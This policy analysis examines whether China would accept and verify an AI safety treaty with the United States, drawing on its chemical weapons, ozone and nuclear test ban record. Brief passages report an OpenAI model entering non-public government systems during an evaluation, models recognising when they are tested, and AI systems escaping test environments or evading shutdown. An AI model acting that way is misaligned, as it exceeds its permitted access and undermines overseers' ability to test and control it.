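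Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. That difficulty depends on the design of the limit. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 lagged American models by four months. If both countries halved their pace, Chinese developers would need eight months to reach what American models can do today. If both accepted a fixed ceiling at today's American level, Chinese developers could catch up in four months while American developers stayed at the ceiling.

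A country that is behind should therefore prefer a ceiling to a general slowdown, and the leader should prefer the reverse. Bessent has said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to keep their technological lead. Given that aim, Washington would probably reject the kind of limit Beijing would find easiest to accept. China's refusal to join a particular plan is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse every plan. The chip controls matter partly because they keep China behind.

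### Whether domestic rules make some commitments cheaper

Those who think domestic regulation matters can accept nearly all of this argument. The leadership decides what China signs, and it cares about status and rivalry. But it also has to consider how hard a commitment would be to carry out, which depends partly on existing rules. A commitment to labelling or pre-release testing would build on procedures that companies already follow, whereas a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would need new rules and create conflict among several ministries.

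On this reply, domestic regulation mostly affects which subjects China takes up internationally. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes China's approach to global AI governance as "selective shaping", according to India's World. He means that China concentrates on areas where it has an advantage, especially technical standards, capacity-building and coalitions of developing countries. Some of that advantage comes from domestic work, since a government with a labelling standard and a large testing system can offer them to WAICO's members as models. That probably helps to explain why the agreement covers governance rules and standards as well as training and technology.

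The reply is weaker on military AI. China has no public AI rules on nuclear weapons, yet human control over their use is its clearest substantive agreement with the United States. Defenders can answer that this commitment was easy to make because Beijing had no known plan to let a machine decide on a launch. That is reasonable, but it means a commitment can be easy to make without domestic regulation.

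This record is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations because nothing in it required China to give up much. China has not yet had to decide on an AI agreement that would delay a major Chinese model, open a laboratory to foreign inspectors or stop a company from publishing weights. On the diplomatic view, Beijing would be seriously interested in such an agreement if Washington offered to accept the same obligation, and the domestic rules would then affect which version its negotiators preferred. They would probably favour tests at release, where the CAC already has power, over checks on training, where no Chinese regulator has much experience.

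The diplomatic view is therefore the better guide to whether China will negotiate, while its domestic rules are a better guide to what it could offer. Neither helps much in predicting whether Beijing would keep a burdensome commitment. Better evidence for that comes from fields where China has already accepted demanding obligations and foreign inspection.

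## What China's earlier treaties show about domestic rules and compliance

China has decades of experience with treaties that cover its factories and its weapons programme. It admits foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has phased out ozone-damaging gases under the Montreal Protocol, and has signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). If domestic regulation prepares China for treaties, its rules on a subject should usually predate its international commitments, and it should comply most reliably where its regulators have the most power.

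### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and has an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). China signed on 13 January 1993, the day the Convention opened for signature. On 27 December 1995, the State Council issued *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995), which cover everyone who makes, trades or uses listed chemicals. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decided on ratification in 1996. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) dates ratification to 25 April 1997, probably the day China deposited its ratification document. The Convention entered into force four days later.

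The State Council issued the rules 16 months before China ratified the Convention. It did so to fulfil China's obligations under the treaty, according to ChemRadar's *What is the background for the revision* (2024), an article on a chemical regulation website. China had already decided to join and was preparing for it, so the earlier date does not show that domestic regulation led to the treaty. The rules also outrank all four sets of AI rules because they are a State Council regulation.

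According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), OPCW inspectors had visited China 621 times by April 2023. Of those visits, 475 were inspections of the kind that covers the chemical industry, more than any other country had received, and 146 concerned weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China in 1945. The total number of visits had reached 710 by March 2025. In 2019 the OPCW also made a technical visit to a small facility at a military institute for chemical defence.

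China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough to inspect, about 28% of the world total. The 475 inspections average about 18 a year, so in a typical year inspectors visit only 1–2% of the sites open to them. The system therefore depends heavily on China declaring its plants honestly, with inspections as a deterrent.

China has been much less willing to give the inspectorate new powers. After the OPCW set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, China argued that the Convention did not allow such a team and voted against the organisation's budget for five years running. It also wants any changes to industrial inspections to place no extra burden on companies. These positions suggest that China will accept intrusive checks that it helped to negotiate and that apply to everyone, but will resist later attempts to extend them.

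Whether China has fully complied with the Convention is disputed. According to the *China Chemical Overview* by NTI, an American nonproliferation group, China declared a small past offensive programme and says it has dismantled it. Earlier American assessments accused it of declaring too little. The US State Department listed no problem with China in its 2012 report, but in recent years it has raised doubts about Chinese research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. Inspections of declared factories would probably not settle a dispute about laboratory research.

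### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol ended almost all production of the gas by 2010. Old foam still leaks it, so emissions could not stop at once, but they should have kept falling.

In 2018 scientists reported that global CFC-11 emissions had instead been rising for several years. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) looked for the source using monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and on Hateruma in Japan. The stations record spikes in pollution when the wind blows from eastern China. The researchers used computer models of the winds to work out where the gas had come from and how much emission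 would produce spikes of that size.

The study found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The study could not locate the rest of the global rise because the two stations receive little air from western China or many other parts of the world.

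CFC-11 emissions alone do not prove a breach, because they could come from old foam. But emissions of two related chemicals in the region were higher than expected, which pointed to new production. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, a later paper on another ozone-depleting gas, concludes that the CFC-11 probably came from production that violated the Protocol. Atmospheric measurements could not identify the companies responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

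Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production facilities. Later measurements from the same two stations showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–2012. This is good evidence that China can bring an industry back into compliance within a few years.

It is less clear how much foreign exposure contributed. Emissions of the related chemicals fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017–2018, perhaps before the first foreign reports in 2018. The Conversation (2019) also describes Chinese closures over several years. Exposure probably sped up a crackdown that had already begun.

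The record since then is mixed. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that emissions of CFC-12, a closely related gas, have continued to fall. However, *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, a study of about 12,000 air samples, found that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. The Protocol allows factories to make other chemicals from carbon tetrachloride, so these emissions do not necessarily violate it.

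HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product, is another problem. According to EHN's *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*, global emissions in 2023 were five times what countries had reported, and measurements traced 40% of them to eastern China. China had installed incinerators with help from the United Nations. But the treaty requires countries to destroy the gas only "to the extent practicable", so a government can do fairly little and still argue that it has complied.

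As with chemical weapons, China made its commitments before it adopted some of the main domestic controls. It joined the Protocol in 1991 and in 2021 accepted its Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs. It began licensing HFC production and use by quota in 2024, according to HKCNA. Officials say China has phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the developing world's reductions, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). Even if that figure is right, illegal CFC-11 production could continue for years alongside those reductions.

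### The nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Only the United States signed earlier. China had no domestic regulatory system that could have led to this decision, since the state itself ran the tests.

In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), Gill and Medeiros attribute China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty mainly to outside pressure and a debate within the government. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about pollution from the test site. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. The military and the weapons scientists said China was "not technically ready" to stop.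 The foreign ministry argued that refusing to sign would damage China's standing, while signing would help secure the peaceful conditions its economy needed. The leadership sided with the foreign ministry.

China carried out six nuclear tests in the 25 months before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, more than twice its usual rate. It dropped its main objections to the treaty text only after announcing in June 1996 that it would stop testing after one more test. Gill and Medeiros write that China's weapons were probably more advanced than Western analysts had thought, which would have made stopping easier to accept.

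China has still not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Russia has withdrawn its ratification. China had insisted that every state able to test must join, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report by Zou Yunhua, an army officer who served in the Chinese delegation.

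In *US can untie the nuclear knot*, Sha Zukang (2014), China's chief negotiator on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, blames American behaviour for the Chinese legislature's hesitation to ratify it. He wrote that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified. Nobody can check this because the US Senate has refused its consent, and Sha had an incentive to blame Washington. The Chinese weapons scientists' old objections may also still matter, since the United States has conducted 1,032 tests and China 45.

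A lack of preparation is a poor explanation for why China has not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty. By 2010 China had set up a national agency to carry out the treaty, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), and it has since brought five monitoring stations on its territory into the international network. Sixteen years after that statement, China's leaders still have not ratified the treaty, even though they had the administrative means to carry it out. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that political will comes first.

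China has declared no nuclear test since it announced a moratorium on 29 July 1996. In February 2026 the United States accused it of a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The head of the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty confirmed that its sensors picked up two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can reliably identify explosions only above about 500 tonnes of TNT, and both events were far smaller. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in the images to support or disprove the accusation.

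If the treaty were in force, its parties could ask for an on-site inspection. Zou writes that China had bargained hard over how those inspections could be abused, so ratifying would mean accepting a procedure it distrusted.

### The order of rules and commitments

| Treaty | Domestic rules before or after commitment | Outside checking | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | After signature (1993), before ratification (1997) | 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025 | Ratified and routinely inspected; some American doubts about compliance |
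| Montreal Protocol | HFC quotas (2024) after acceptance of the Kigali Amendment (2021) | Air measurements, including from South Korea and Japan | Large reductions; illegal CFC-11 production, later brought down |
| CTBT | Preparations after signature (1996), no ratification | Seismic and other sensors; no on-site inspection until the treaty is in force | No declared test since 1996; one disputed accusation |

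Domestic rules did not predict what China signed in any of these cases, but they mattered more for carrying out the commitments. To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, China set up a joint body of 17 government departments, an office in the industry ministry and agencies in the provinces. An AI treaty would probably require something similar, and the CAC would not necessarily be in charge.

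### What carries over to AI

China has signed treaties first and written the rules to implement them later, and this pattern is a fairly good guide for AI. The lack of a binding Chinese test for AI-assisted weapons is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse a treaty requiring one. Its early rules on chatbots are likewise weak evidence that it would accept a treaty.

The pressure that worked in the 1990s may not work now. China was then trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and it still received Japanese aid. Gill and Medeiros concluded that China was far less inclined to cooperate without international consensus or pressure. There is no consensus on AI for China to join, since the United States opposes global rules.

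China accepted chemical inspectors even though chemical companies, like AI companies, have trade secrets, so its objection to foreign checks is not absolute. But testing a chatbot, unlike sampling a storage tank, would touch on political content.

The CFC-11 case shows the risk of relying on the state's control of its companies. The central government had accepted the ban, but manufacturers in two industrial provinces apparently ignored it for years. AI developers that do not offer a public service may be harder to find than foam factories, because the filing system does not require them to file.

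Outside checks on compliance carry over least well from these treaties to AI. Monitoring stations outside Beijing's control detected CFC-11 that drifted from China, and instruments around the world can detect a large enough nuclear explosion. By contrast, someone can copy a model's weights without releasing anything that a foreign sensor could detect. A large data centre is visible and uses a lot of electricity, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether the models inside could help make a pathogen.

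AI also changes much faster. The rise in CFC-11 emissions began around 2013, and scientists reported it about five years later. The ozone layer could recover from such a delay, but discovering a forbidden AI model five years late would probably be useless. Monitoring is still incomplete even under the ozone treaty. Delegates were discussing better regional measurements and illegal trade in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

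The treaties China has kept best also required it to give up things it could do without. Foam makers had substitutes for CFC-11, and China said it had already ended its chemical weapons programme. Advanced AI is a national priority with no obvious substitute, so the nuclear test ban is a closer comparison. China stopped testing only after a hurried series of explosions, and a government that expected a limit on AI capabilities would have a similar reason to train its strongest model before signing.

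## One possible commitment traced through China's existing rules

A specific commitment makes it easier to see what China's existing rules could support. One possible subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November 2026 that China and the United States discuss this next. Abiri called the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September a good first step, but warnings work only after something has gone wrong. Abiri also sees an obstacle in American policy.

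In this example, a hypothetical treaty between China and the United States requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before releasing them or using them internally. Under the treaty, each government also promises to warn the other quickly of serious AI incidents.

Both halves have some support in China. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes discussions that included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Proposals there included mandatory testing of high-risk systems before deployment and international early warning systems for frontier models. Concordia AI reports that the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, has proposed cross-border early warning and emergency protocols that could halt a model's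 deployment.

American specialists are more cautious. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Lewis said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. At the same event, Matt Sheehan argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding restraints. The hypothetical treaty therefore goes well beyond what the two governments are likely to agree on soon.

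### Which developers are covered

The CAC's filing lists would be a good start, since they name the companies with public chatbots. Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts models not offered to the public, so it would need amending to cover internal use. A definition of "most capable" is also missing.

Amending Article 2 could be politically difficult. Sun Bingyan, a scholar at China's University of International Relations, says the two governments still have to sort out which questions are AI safety risks and which belong to the regulation of research and development. A duty to test a model before a company's own engineers use it would address a safety risk and also regulate research and development.

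Training compute seems like an obvious way to define the most capable models, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can compare the estimate with the chips the company has. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic showed the weakness of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in December 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to better algorithms and thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

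A reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* says that "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. But a treaty that covered only one or two models per company would still miss others with nearly the same abilities. A high compute threshold might also cover some American models and hardly any Chinese ones, because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and a strong reason to use less compute.

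Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged governments to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. That would help for a while. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations this year would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The two governments would have to keep renegotiating the threshold, and each cut would cover more harmless models.

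OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss to pace their work. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on an index that combines many benchmarks (149 against 137), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse and lose almost no revenue, because customers do not pay for low loss.

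A benchmark index is harder to fake because a developer would have to lie or make its product worse. It can be measured only once a model exists, but that is early enough for this treaty, which requires tests before use and does not limit training. The governments could require danger tests for any model that scores close to the best public model. TC260 plans to grade AI risks partly by how intelligent a system is, so China could add such a rule to the grading standard, though that standard is still voluntary.

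### State and military developers

State-owned companies that offer public chatbots have to file like any other provider. Universities and state research institutes do not have to file if they don't offer their models to the public, so the amendment to Article 2 would have to name them.

Military developers are much harder to include. Under the Legislation Law, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, makes the rules that apply inside them, so the CAC could not order a military laboratory to test a model even if it rewrote its own measures. China's one AI treaty, the WAICO agreement, avoids the problem by covering only civilian AI.

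The hypothetical treaty would probably do the same, since neither government is likely to let the other learn what its military models can do. As long as armed forces use models from civilian companies, civilian testing would still cover part of what they use. But an exemption would give both governments a reason to move their most sensitive work into military laboratories.

Chinese security rules extend a little further into defence than the AI rules do. A 2021 State Council regulation lists the defence technology industry among the sectors whose important networks count as "critical information infrastructure". A defence manufacturer that runs such a network must report a cyberattack on it, even if none of the four sets of AI rules applies to its models.

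### What developers report

A company that files a public chatbot with regulators already writes a self-assessment, and Article 19 of the measures lets regulators ask for details of its training data and algorithm. The security standard, GB/T 45654-2025, would need new tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, which are fairly easy to add to a recommended standard. China would also need a reporting form for models that companies use internally.

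The form could be short. For each model, a company might give the date of the tests, the dangerous abilities it tested, the scores, and the date staff first used the model for ordinary work. The company would have to run the tests with the model's refusals switched off or trained away.

The other government would see little of this under current practice, because the CAC does not publish test results. The CAC would need a rule allowing it to share a summary abroad, and companies would want to know exactly what the summary would contain.

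The United States has a secrecy problem too. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials worried that publishing the thresholds would reveal something about American cyber operations. Each government could therefore truthfully report that a model had passed a test that the other government had never seen.

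Both governments would need to know at least some of the treaty's tests. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest area for technical exchange, because neither government wants that knowledge to spread to third parties. Cyber testing is more sensitive, partly because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

### Who checks the results

A danger test lasting a few weeks could run alongside the CAC's existing review of a public release, since officials can already keep a chatbot offline in the meantime. Article 17 would need amending to require the test and name the body that runs it.

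No Chinese body has both the expertise and the authority to do this. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. In China, the agencies with a stake include the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the foreign ministry, the police, the state security ministry and the military, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks. Technical expertise is improving. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and that CAICT has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks.

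Internal use is a bigger legal problem. The CAC would need a law or a State Council decision to forbid a company from running its own model on its own computers. The treaty might be the reason to adopt one, as the Chemical Weapons Convention was for China's rules on chemicals.

It is also hard to say when internal use begins, because engineers work with early versions of a model throughout its training. One possible answer is Amodei's suggestion to wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that staff have time to evaluate it. The delay would matter because companies' best models are often internal. For example, Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was unreleased and already in internal use. It scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model.

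For public releases, the United States would have to change more than China. The June order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but this is voluntary, and CAISI, which has the most testing expertise, cannot block a model. Washington also suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A treaty on that basis would require less of Chinese companies than the CAC's existing review does, at least formally.

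### How a warning reaches the other state

China's rules requiring fast reporting of cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one. The table shows the deadlines, as the CAC explained them when it published the rules.

| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline | Onward report of a major incident |
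| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical information infrastructure | Department that protects the sector, and the police | 1 hour | To the national CAC and police ministry within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and state bodies | Their own department's cybersecurity office | 2 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |
| Everyone else, including most AI companies | Provincial CAC office | 4 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |

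News of a major incident at an ordinary AI company should therefore reach Beijing within five hours. Companies can report by hotline, website, email or fax. Those that hide, delay or falsify a report face heavier punishment if serious harm follows, while those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape it. That leniency would be useful in a treaty because the first people to learn of an AI incident usually work for the company that caused it.

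The definition of an incident is the weak point. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes an incident under the rules as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has negative effects on the nation, society and the economy. The causes can include software defects, so an AI agent disabling a Chinese company's servers would probably qualify. A laboratory that discovered its model could design a pathogen would have no incident to report, because the discovery would not have harmed any network, information system or data.

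A recent American case shows a different gap. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. CCTV, China's state broadcaster, reported that OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September.

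If a Chinese company's agent did the same to an American agency, the company might not have to report it, because the harm would be to a foreign network and "the nation" in the Chinese rules presumably means China. Even if it did, the incident would rank low. Mondaq, a legal information site, lists triggers for the gravest incidents that include leaks of personal data on at least 100 million people and disruption to utilities that affects over 10 million. Below the "major" level, the provincial office does not have to tell Beijing within the hour, so Washington might hear of the break-in from its own agency before it heard from China.

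The CAC could fix much of this by amending the grading guide attached to the rules. It could add a category for AI systems that escape their test environment, enter someone else's network or evade shutdown, and require any such event to be reported to Beijing wherever the harm occurs. A Chinese standards body has also published guidelines on AI emergency response, but according to AI Safety in China, they mention frontier risks only briefly.

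No rule covers the last step, sending the information from Beijing to Washington. The CAC would hold the information, but the foreign ministry or the trade negotiators might run the channel, and someone would have to decide what to pass on. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese media account 玉渊谭天, which interviewed people close to the talks, lists what the governments still had to settle: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It adds that they first need a common definition of "major risk".

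The two governments might agree more easily on a narrow definition. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposed system as covering incidents that threaten national security. The Australian case might not have qualified. A system between the two countries would also leave out Australia, the victim.

Vague criteria are risky even if both governments mean well. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information, including incidents already in public reports. That would give officials practice, but it would help little in the first hours of an incident that nobody else knew about.

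Governments would probably be most reluctant to report military incidents. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that the American military had prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence just in time. A treaty limited to civilian developers might not require a state to warn others about such a case, even though their ships could be at risk.

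### What an outsider can verify

To prove to Beijing that it is complying, a Chinese company opens test accounts, answers questions and hands over documents, and the CAC can punish it for lying. Another government has none of these powers and no particular reason to accept the CAC's word, so it would need evidence it could check itself. China would not want that evidence to reveal trade secrets or how the company handles political content.

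Reported test results are easier to check for Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. CAISI could download a new model, run the agreed tests on its own servers and compare the scores with those China had reported. A wide difference would mean that someone had tested badly or lied. Chinese testers could not do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are not public. Even where a re-test is possible, it cannot show whether the company ran its own test before or after release, and it comes too late to prevent harm.

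Testing is hard to verify for internal models. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested the models inside.

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore rely on monitoring compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, type of work, model and user, and publish the totals. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough for a slowdown agreement, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

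An error of 6% may still be too large. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. A company with 500,000 such chips could hide a run of that size if the error let it disguise 6% of its work. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models needed less computation than that. Auditing would still stop larger projects and make small ones riskier, but it could not prove that no untested model existed. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, where neither government would control the logs.

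backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about a proposal called Plan A, which would let companies share their algorithms safely because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If small clusters are enough, that reasoning fails. A commenter on the post adds that secret projects would be easier than the plan's authors assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

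Outside evaluators working in companies could find out more than any meter could measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would have the same kind of access as the company's own risk staff, verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. A treaty could use such evaluators if it let them report to both governments. No Chinese rule provides for them, and the third-party checkers that CAC researchers have described would report to Chinese regulators.

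Even evaluators with generous access cannot always publish what they find. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence it had to leave out. If an American company will not let an American evaluator publish such material, a Chinese company is very unlikely to let it reach Washington.

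The treaty could copy METR's arrangement. Inspectors whom both governments accept would see everything relevant to the danger tests and publish only a result and a list of what they withheld. China accepts foreign inspectors at its chemical plants, so it might accept them here too. But chemical inspectors can trust their samples, whereas models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored highest for this awareness among four models from the same training round. The technical exchanges Sheehan suggests include work on this problem and on building test environments that a model cannot escape. Both countries would need that work before either could rely on its own tests or the other's.
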